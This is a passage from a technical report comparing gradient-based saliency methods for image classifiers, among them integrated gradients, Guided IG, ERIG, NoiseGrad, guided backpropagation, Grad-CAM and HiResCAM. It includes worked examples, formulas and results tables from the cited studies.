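They also found that the gradient along the path was often an order of magnitude larger than the part of it that pointed along the path. Only that part changes the output. One might expect the rest to cancel over many steps, but the gradients at different steps were correlated, so the noise accumulated. A ripple in two features shows how this can happen. Let

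f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The feature x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.02. On the straight path x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the ripple stays at its steepest point and the gradient is (11, −10) throughout. Integrated gradients returns 11 and −10. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, yet both are badly misleading.

The final multiplication causes a different problem because it copies the image into the map. Suppose a network computes only the average brightness of an image. Its gradient is the same for every pixel, but with a black reference its integrated-gradients map is a faint copy of the image, including its edges. The map correctly shows how much each pixel adds relative to black, but a viewer could mistake the sharp outlines for evidence that the network detects edges.

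### Bending the path

Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10 per cent with the smallest gradients towards the image. It does this to avoid directions where the gradient is steep. Completeness still holds, but the path now depends on the image and the derivation of F no longer applies.

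In the two-feature ripple, an idealised version that moves one feature at a time in tiny steps gives each feature about 0.5. This is much better than 11 and −10, but x₂ still receives half the credit even though it has almost no effect.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared maps on real images by measuring how well each map separated the pixels inside a region marked by people from those outside it. A random map scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. All the path methods below used a black reference. "Anchors" are points at which Guided IG has to return to the straight line.

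| Map | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, no network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Raw gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

On Open Images, integrated gradients scored below an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Guided IG improved scores on both sets of everyday photographs, but without anchors it failed on the retinal images. Averaging over two random references raised the integrated gradients score from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retinal images.

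Agreement with human markings is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. A second test, which used no markings, revealed the highlighted regions to the network and recorded how quickly its confidence recovered. With Inception, Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546 and integrated gradients scored 0.499. On Open Images the scores were 0.701 and 0.694, but Guided IG without anchors scored 0.634.

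Kapishnikov and colleagues also tried paths that start and end at the same image. They took zero as the correct attribution for every pixel, because every such path has a reverse with the opposite attributions. Integrated gradients had 3.6 to 5.2 times the squared error of Guided IG. However, smaller attributions score better on this test, and Guided IG is designed to keep them small.

### Sharing out each step differently

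Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path but divide the credit for each step in a new way. When the output changes by δf between neighbouring points on the path, their method, ERIG, gives feature i the amount wᵢ δf, with

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient entry at that point and τ is a temperature, which they set to 3. Of all the divisions that reserve a given amount of credit for steep features, this one is the most even, as measured by entropy. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. The formula has no factor xᵢ − sᵢ, so it does not copy the image into the map, and a black pixel can receive credit.

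A higher temperature τ makes the weights more even and less responsive to changes in the gradient. Myana and colleagues split the change in a map caused by a small input change into two parts, one from the network's response and one from shifts in the weights. They prove that their bound on the second part shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. An infinite temperature would remove the second part, but every pixel would then have the same attribution.

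On six ImageNet classifiers, ERIG led the next-best method by an average of only 0.44 per cent on tests that depend on the ranking of pixels, but its lead in stability averaged about 55-fold. On ResNet101, for example, its max-sensitivity was 0.000086, compared with 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.010 for IDGI, which divides each step in proportion to gᵢ².

Part of this lead may come from scale. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, the weights are approximately

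wᵢ ≈ (1/N) [1 + (gᵢ² − m)/τ]

where N is the number of features and m is the mean of the squared gradients. Each pixel then gets a nearly equal share plus a small variation, and that variation ranks the pixels exactly as gᵢ² does. Such a map would rank pixels much as IDGI does at each step while fluctuating far less in absolute terms. Max-sensitivity does not correct for this, since dividing every attribution by 100 also divides max-sensitivity by 100. On a measure that does adjust for the size of the map, ERIG's lead over the next-best method was between 1.4-fold and 13-fold. Scale is probably not the whole story, because Myana and colleagues report that the weights become as concentrated as IDGI's where the output changes quickly.

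The even division also gives some attribution to features that have no effect on the function, because ERIG's weights are never zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists zero attribution for such features among the common requirements. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and τ = 3, ERIG gives 0.58 to x₁ and 0.42 to x₂, although x₂ has no effect on f.

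In the same experiments, Guided IG did worse than plain integrated gradients on a pixel-deletion test for all six classifiers, and its attributions overlapped less with the labelled object. It was also slower, taking 31.7 milliseconds per step against 1.6 for plain integrated gradients and 2.0 for ERIG. Each point on Guided IG's path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the points cannot run through the network together.

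### NoiseGrad: averaging over networks

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) observe in *NoiseGrad* that SmoothGrad's recommended noise is strong enough to reduce a classifier's accuracy significantly. They conjecture that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies of the image land near the decision boundary, where the network switches between classes and its gradient is steep. If so, one could equally well leave the image in place and move the boundary by changing the weights.

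NoiseGrad multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With W for the trained weights, ηₘ for the m-th set of factors and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the map is

NG(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ∇f(x; W ⊙ ηₘ)

The surrogate is the mean of the perturbed networks, f̄(x) = E[f(x; W ⊙ η)]. As with SmoothGrad, the expected map is the exact gradient of this average, because the noise does not depend on x. If the network were linear, f̄ would equal f, because the product of independent factors with mean 1 also has mean 1. The smoothing comes from the ReLUs, because noise in the weights shifts the inputs at which they switch on or off.

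For a unit in the first layer with weights wᵢ, this noise shifts the signal entering the ReLU by a random amount with standard deviation σ√(Σwᵢ²xᵢ²). Under SmoothGrad, the standard deviation is σ√(Σwᵢ²). Weight noise therefore blurs more where the input values are large, and a feature with value zero adds no blur in that layer.

To set σ, Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the classifier loses about 5 per cent of its accuracy advantage over guessing. A ten-class network with 90 per cent accuracy, for example, would drop to 86 per cent. This rule limits how far the surrogate's behaviour can differ from the network's, which SmoothGrad's fixed noise percentages do not. Their combined method, FusionGrad, averages over both noisy images and noisy networks.

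Their main test images were handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the location of the evidence was known. The scores below are averages over 256 images for a small ResNet. Localisation is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall in a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total attribution of 32 random pixels and the drop in the output when those pixels are set to black.

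| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

The improvement is clearest in max-sensitivity. The gains in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 0.15), although Bykov and colleagues report that FusionGrad's advantage over either method alone is statistically significant. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, all the methods' maps changed, but those of NoiseGrad and FusionGrad changed slightly less than SmoothGrad's, which suggests that these maps depend a little less on what the network has learned.

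NoiseGrad takes more computation per sample than SmoothGrad, because each sample requires new noise for every weight, and a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels. SmoothGrad can also run a batch of noisy images through one network, whereas NoiseGrad requires a separate pass for each noisy network. But Bykov and colleagues found that 10 samples were enough for NoiseGrad, compared with the usual 50 for SmoothGrad. FusionGrad requires 100 gradients when it uses 10 noisy images for each of 10 noisy networks.

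### One kind of fit, many neighbourhoods

The table shows how much the distribution matters, using the average slope of the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. SmoothGrad's σ of 0.4 is 20 per cent of the range from 0 to 2, and NoiseGrad's factor multiplies the weight on x.

| Method | What varies | Average slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Nothing | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 | The input, close to 2 | 0.006 |
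| NoiseGrad, σ = 0.4 | The weight on x | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients, before multiplication | The input, from 0 to 2 | 0.5 |

All four values are correct. The function is flat near x = 2, and a modest change in the weight seldom moves the kink as far as x = 2. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the function rises on average by half a unit per unit of x.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods, including the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, as local fits. Each method approximates the network by a linear function over some neighbourhood of the input. For SmoothGrad, the fitted coefficients w minimise

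E‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖²

and the solution is the mean gradient, because the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points. The neighbourhood is a Gaussian cloud around x, which shrinks to a single point for the raw gradient. For integrated gradients with a reference of zero, the neighbourhood is the line of dimmed images αx. In that case the fit uses derivatives with respect to each pixel's dimming factor instead of the pixel itself, which is where the multiplication by x comes from.

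Han and colleagues propose that a method should at least recover a network that is linear. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient return the coefficients w of such a network, whereas integrated gradients returns wᵢxᵢ. They fix this by dropping the multiplication by xᵢ, which leaves exactly the gradient of F, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

They also prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, a second neighbourhood can be formed from the line between x and the input in the network's domain where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on that line is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over the whole domain. For the saturating function on the range from 0 to 2, the best straight line is 0.25 + 0.5x, which misses by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2. Every linear explanation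 is therefore off by at least 0.25 somewhere in that range. The theorem does not show that the second neighbourhood contains realistic inputs, and its bound is zero if the network is linear.

In their experiments on tables of health and credit data, the ranking of methods depended on the test. When they set features to zero, integrated gradients and the methods that switch features on and off did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. A test that blackens pixels therefore favours methods with a black reference.

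This account does not cover NoiseGrad. NoiseGrad's map is also a mean, and so the closest single vector to a set of gradients, but those gradients come from networks with perturbed weights at the same input. Even if the map fit them perfectly, that would not show that it describes the original network at any input.

A local fit can also be accurate and still reveal little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation provides no tangible information about a complex function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For example, an average slope of 0.5 between 0 and 2 is consistent with a steady rise, a rise that stops halfway, or a sudden jump at any point. To tell these apart, a user would need at least the map, the neighbourhood and the size of the fitting error.

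## Guided backpropagation: discarding negative gradients

SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and NoiseGrad all average true gradients, taken at altered inputs or in altered networks. Guided backpropagation instead makes a single backward pass and changes the rule at each ReLU to block negative gradients. The resulting maps are crisp, often showing the outline of an object on a nearly blank background, but they hardly change when the class being explained changes.

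### Four rules for the same ReLU

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show which part of an image activates a unit high up in a network. An earlier method, deconvolution, does this by sending a signal from the unit back down to the pixels. To pass the signal through a max-pooling layer, it uses the position of the largest value in each patch, but the paper's network had no max-pooling. Without those positions, deconvolution failed to produce recognisable pictures from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them.

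A ReLU with input z outputs a = max(0, z) and receives the gradient R from the layer above. Each method passes R on unchanged if its condition holds and otherwise passes on 0.

| Method | Condition for passing R on |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |
| RectGrad | aR > τ |

A negative R means a larger output from this unit would lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show what raises the score, so they set negative values of R to zero. They acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient and call it an "imputed version".

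Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) introduced RectGrad in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They filled the top-left corner of every training image with random pixels and found that the raw gradient of the trained network was nonzero there, although the corner contained no information about the class. They attribute this to irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs along with relevant ones. RectGrad therefore sets the threshold τ at a high percentile of aR in each layer, the 98th in their main comparison. It then multiplies the map by the image and drops negative values. With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation followed by those two steps. Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so every percentile between about 20 and 80 gives a threshold near zero and nearly the same map.

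A function with two hidden units shows what the rules do:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

At (1, 1) both units are active, so f equals x₂ nearby and the raw gradient is (0, 1). Guided backpropagation discards the second unit's gradient because its output weight is −1, which leaves only the first unit's contribution, (1, 1). This map gives x₁ as much credit as x₂, although a small change in x₁ has no effect on the output. Deconvolution and RectGrad with τ = 0 also give (1, 1). At (−1, −1), where both units are off, deconvolution still gives (1, 1), while the raw gradient, guided backpropagation and RectGrad give (0, 0).

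### A surrogate for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, guided backpropagation has an exact surrogate. Write the network as

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The gradient that arrives at unit i is its output weight vᵢ. Guided backpropagation keeps the unit if vᵢ is positive and the unit is active, so its map is the sum of max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ over the active units. This is the gradient of

f⁺(x) = Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

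which is the original network with its negative output weights removed. In the example, f⁺ is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which equals 2 at (1, 1), where f equals 1. The surrogate has fewer kinks than the network, but those that remain are just as sharp. Mehrpanah and colleagues found guided maps smoother than raw gradient maps in one network and grainier in another.

Removing the negative weights also removes all evidence against a class. Suppose the same two hidden units feed a second class with score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₁). At (1, 1) its raw gradient is (−2, 1), so x₁ counts strongly against this class. The guided map is (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for x₁ and is identical to the map for the first class.

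In deeper networks there may be no surrogate function at all. Add a second hidden layer to the example:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − 1)

For positive inputs, F equals ReLU(x₂ − 1). The guided map is (0, 0) where x₂ < 1 and (1, 1) where x₂ > 1. This map cannot be the gradient of any function, because its integral around some closed loops is not zero. One such loop is the rectangle with corners at x₁ = 1 and 2 and x₂ = 0.5 and 1.5. Going from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2 adds 0 along the bottom side but 1 along the top, and the contributions from the two vertical sides cancel around the loop.

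Mehrpanah and colleagues class guided backpropagation as a perturbation method, but it also doesn't fit their formula for that group, which is an average of true gradients, E[∇f(x̃)], over altered inputs x̃. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), so its slope is always 0 or 1. For positive x, guided backpropagation returns 2, which no average of zeros and ones can equal. If a single ReLU computes the same function, it returns 1. Because the map depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes, this report classes guided backpropagation as a structural modification.

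### Redrawing the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided maps look good because the method partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the class. Their proof concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. All the network's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

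Consider one patch y of the image. Each filter w that is active there contributes max(v, 0) w to the map, where v is the weight from that unit to the explained class. With many filters, the average contribution approaches

E[max(v, 0)] · E[w 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. The active filters all point to the same side as y. Their components in other directions cancel, and the components along y add up. Each patch of the map is therefore a rescaled copy of the same patch of the image, and together the patches redraw the picture. The class enters only through v, and the average of max(v, 0) is the same for every class. Because of the division by ‖y‖, a faint patch comes out as strong as a bright one, so the copy has its local contrast evened out.

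For the raw gradient, the first factor is E[v], which is zero, so only random noise is left. Deconvolution also includes inactive filters, so its second factor is E[w], which is zero too. Adding max-pooling makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation, because max-pooling mostly selects active units. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a random network with a pooling layer.

The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For 3 × 3 colour patches, which contain 27 numbers each, on the order of a thousand filters give an error below 0.1. A fully connected unit takes the whole image as input, so recovery needs far more units. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even when the image was shrunk to 64 pixels square, 70,000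 fully connected units did worse than 64 filters.

The argument is looser for trained weights, which are not independent normal draws. Trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, and patches that match no filter drop out, so the recovery is only partial. To explain why the class still makes no difference, Nie and colleagues compare histograms of the weights into two units of the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. Because the histograms look alike, they infer that the guided maps of all units in that layer are nearly the same. But weights with the same histogram can be attached to entirely different features.

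The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

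Finally, they computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps were much more similar for guided backpropagation and deconvolution than for the raw gradient. Noise alone can make two raw gradient maps differ, so the large distance between them is weak evidence that the raw gradient depends on the class. The small distance for guided backpropagation is stronger evidence that its maps depend little on the class.

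Kim and colleagues argue that this analysis does not apply to RectGrad, because the product aR does not follow a normal distribution and the threshold varies from layer to layer. They also show examples of RectGrad maps that change when an altered image fools the network. But RectGrad could still behave as the proof describes even if it does not meet the proof's assumptions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested RectGrad at the recommended 98th percentile and found that its maps, like those of guided backpropagation and deconvolution, were insensitive to the weights of the later layers.

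### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, generalise the image-recovery result. They measure how closely a map R resembles the image x by the cosine of the angle between them:

α(R, x) = R·x / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

In the two-unit example at (1, 1), the raw gradient (0, 1) has an alignment of 0.71 with the input, and the guided map (1, 1) has an alignment of 1.

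Zheng and colleagues' theory covers any "negative filtering rule", meaning a rule that drops terms from the backward pass in a way that increases the product of the map with the activations below. If one ignores the offsets, as they do, an active unit with output a and incoming gradient R adds aR to that product. Guided backpropagation qualifies because it drops the units with negative R, whose contributions are negative. RectGrad and some versions of LRP also qualify. A larger product doesn't guarantee a larger cosine, however, because the map may also become longer, and the theorems need further assumptions about the weights.

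The first theorem is that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, the map approximates the input. The weights need not be normally distributed as long as they are isotropic, meaning no direction is more likely than another. The second theorem is meant to extend this result down through many layers. Its premise is that the weight vectors in a layer have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. If the signal arriving at the layer is perfectly aligned with its activations, the map below aligns with the input at least as well as it would if the signal's entries were independent and random.

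Zheng and colleagues tested these claims on VGG-16. When they switched from the ordinary rule to a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting at the top, alignment rose steadily. It rose less in the trained network, whose weight vectors are further from being equal in length and orthogonal. Among random weights, those drawn from a ring, which are isotropic but not normally distributed, aligned about as well as normally distributed ones, while weights with each entry uniform between −1 and 1 aligned much worse.

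A lack of isotropy probably doesn't explain the poor result for uniform weights. If a filter's entries are independent, with mean 0 and equal variance, then w·y is a sum of many small independent terms and is close to normal. The calculation for a single patch then gives nearly the same answer as before.

From this theory, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a guided map shows the input information the network uses, and that one should not read it as a list of scores. To test this, they fed the maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Let c be the list of contributions that the last layer's features make to the explained class for the original image, and c* the same list for the map. Their measure is

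S = 1 − ‖c* − c‖₁ / ‖c‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The scores fell into two groups, and the network classified images in the higher group correctly more often. The correlation is interesting, but an exact copy of the image would get a perfect score of 1. The measure therefore can't distinguish a map that selects the information used from one that reproduces everything.

The idea that guided maps show the information a network uses fits the convolutional layers best, since training those layers makes the background fade. It fits the final decision less well because, if the map is the same for two classes, it can't show which of the remaining information favoured one over the other.

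### Randomising the weights

The best-known evidence against guided backpropagation comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a map explains a trained network, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. In the main version of the test, they randomised the top layer, then the top two, and so on down to the input, comparing each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised each layer on its own.

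They tested Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, randomising it in 17 stages, and two smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways: the rank correlation of pixel values, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the correlation between histograms of edge directions, and SSIM, a standard index of how alike two pictures look. In a related test, they trained the smaller networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

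| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled before training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more fragmented |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs lose all correlation almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still looks relevant |

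With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the object stays visible because both methods multiply by the image. Guided backpropagation does not, but Adebayo and colleagues note that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They show how a single convolutional layer can produce edges without any training. The gradient is constant in a uniform region because the same units are active around every pixel, but it changes at an edge, where different units become active.

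Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the original code that exaggerated part of the result by keeping guided maps identical even after randomisation had reached the early layers. In their own version, the maps still stayed nearly the same when they randomised the later layers. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who randomised single layers of VGG-16 and found that a random first layer blurred the guided map but a random late convolutional layer left it clean.

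### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object first to the way the test measures similarity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A generator of random pictures would therefore pass the test with one of the best possible scores. The raw gradient may owe part of its good result to its noise.

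They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and if a pixel has no effect on those layers' output, it has no effect on the network's output before or after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs, equal in number, with one group at least ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent. Skip connections can preserve even some of the network's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated.

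Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong activations. They traced guided maps back from only the strongest 10 per cent of active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10 per cent. The two maps were nearly identical when traced from the upper layers. They argue that random weights leave the alignment intact, however strong the activations are. They did find that the maps deteriorated when they deleted nearly all the weights in the top layers, but such a network passes on so little signal that the cause is hard to isolate.

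Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation does well on a different test. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred versions and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the raw gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This is evidence that guided maps find regions that matter to the network. But most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and blurring its edges should hurt the prediction even if the map would have been the same for any other class. Sixt and colleagues similarly note that images with a single object hide insensitivity to the class.

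The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided maps can reflect what a network has learned. However, every layer of the random network was random, so the difference could come from learning in the early layers alone.

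Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether weights affect a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. The raw gradient therefore can't be considered better than other methods just because its map changed most. Guided backpropagation is still open to criticism, since Sarpong and Commey give it as their example of a method that fails such checks because of its altered backward rule.

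The most direct evidence comes from a test on the trained VGG-16, without randomizing any weights. Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. Methods that responded to the class had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8, while those that failed, including guided backpropagation, had values close to 1. Noise can lower a method's SSIM, but it can't explain a value near 1. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity to class may do little harm when an image contains no evidence for competing classes. They mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, in which the whole brain is affected and local features are enough to predict the diagnosis.

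## Grad-CAM: explaining only the upper part of the network

Guided backpropagation draws sharp outlines that hardly change with the class. Grad-CAM's maps are soft patches of colour, but they move from the cat to the dog when one explains "dog" instead of "cat". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) achieved this in *Grad-CAM* by stopping the backward pass at a layer near the output, so the method never computes a derivative with respect to a pixel.

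### From feature maps to a heat map

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Later layers have coarser grids, and their filters respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 × 14 positions.

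Let Aₖₚ be the activation of channel k at position p, and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM then takes four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and differentiate the logit s of the explained class with respect to every activation in the chosen layer. This gives gₖₚ = ∂s/∂Aₖₚ.
2. Average each channel's gradient over all positions: αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ gₖₚ.
3. Weight the channels, add them up and keep only positive values: Mₚ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖₚ).
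4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

If a layer has one channel and two positions, with activations (1, 3) and gradients (4, 0), the average gradient is 2 and the Grad-CAM map is (2, 6). The second position gets three times as much credit as the first, although a small change in its activation would not affect the logit. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (4, 0) instead.

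### What stands in for the network

Write the network as f(x) = h(A(x)), where A stands for the layers up to the chosen one and h for the layers above it. Grad-CAM differentiates only h, and in effect replaces it with the linear function

g(A) = Σₖ αₖ Σₚ Aₖₚ

Before step 3 discards the negative values, the map is this sum split up by position. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a "partial linearization" of the layers above. The surrogate adds up each channel over the whole image and feeds the totals into one linear layer, so its output doesn't depend on where a feature occurs. Of all weights that are the same at every position, αₖ is the closest to the true gradients in squared distance, because it is their mean. But the weights vary between images, so each image has its own surrogate, and an explanation gap for Grad-CAM can only be an analogy.

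Grad-CAM uses the layers below the chosen one only in the forward pass. When step 4 enlarges the map, it assumes that each activation belongs to the part of the image at the same relative position, without computing which pixels produced it. In VGG-16, each position on the 14 × 14 grid corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, but a region 196 pixels wide, out of 224, can influence it through the thirteen convolutional layers and four pooling layers in between. Pixels near the centre of that region usually matter most, so the assumption often works. But if an activation above the cat's head depended on something 80 pixels away, the map would not show this.

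### Low resolution and averaging

Step 4 spreads a coarse grid of 196 numbers over 50,176 pixels, which would make any map look smooth. Even random numbers would come out as soft blobs, so the smoothness is not evidence about the network's gradients.

Averaging the gradient over positions has a less predictable effect. It removes all spatial variation in the gradient but leaves the variation in the activations. The table shows three cases with the same activations and average gradient.

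| Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Position-by-position product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (2, 6) | (4, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 6) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |

Grad-CAM gives the same map every time. When the gradients are (3, 1), the product of gradients and activations is flat but the Grad-CAM map is uneven, so averaging the gradients can make a map less smooth. When the gradients are equal, averaging them doesn't change the map.

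### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object that the averaging step can highlight places the network did not use. Their method, HiResCAM, leaves it out:

Mₚ = Σₖ gₖₚAₖₚ

Despite its name, HiResCAM produces a map on the same 14 × 14 grid as Grad-CAM when both use the same layer of VGG-16. Any difference between the two maps therefore comes from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients.

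Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, one that gives every activation its own weight. The logit is then

s = b + Σₚ Σₖ wₖₚAₖₚ

The gradient gₖₚ equals the weight wₖₚ, so the HiResCAM value at each position is what that position adds to the logit, and the values sum to s − b. This is completeness with all-zero activations as the reference. If the two-position example is such a network with b = 0, its logit is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4. The HiResCAM map sums to 4, while the Grad-CAM map sums to 8.

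HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer. It applies to positions in the feature maps, not to input pixels, so HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, leaves it uncertain which pixels produced an activation. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them.

Many other networks end in global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, followed by one linear layer. In these networks the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, as in the last row of the table, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree exactly at the last convolutional layer. Up to a constant factor, they also agree with class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only for this design. Standard ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet have this design, so the objection to averaging the gradient does not apply to them at that layer.

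Draelos and Carin therefore built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling and trained them to recognise 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM it was 0, which already follows from the proof.

Draelos and Carin also had five crowd workers judge each of 250 pairs of maps. The workers more often called the Grad-CAM map rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the named object in 18. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 per cent against 29.1 on the ResNet variant and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet variant. Its maps therefore looked better to people and fitted the objects better, even though they misrepresent the network's computation. Draelos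 and Carin conclude, as the wolf classifier also suggests, that overlap with an object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct.

In examples from chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs as the evidence for lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a prediction that was actually based on the lungs.

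### Why only late layers work

Applying Grad-CAM to earlier layers gives maps on a finer grid, but these maps usually locate objects less accurately. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, tested Grad-CAM at different layers of a ResNet50 with the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the object. At the last convolutional stage, Grad-CAM scored 90.3 per cent on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. At most other layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.6 per cent.

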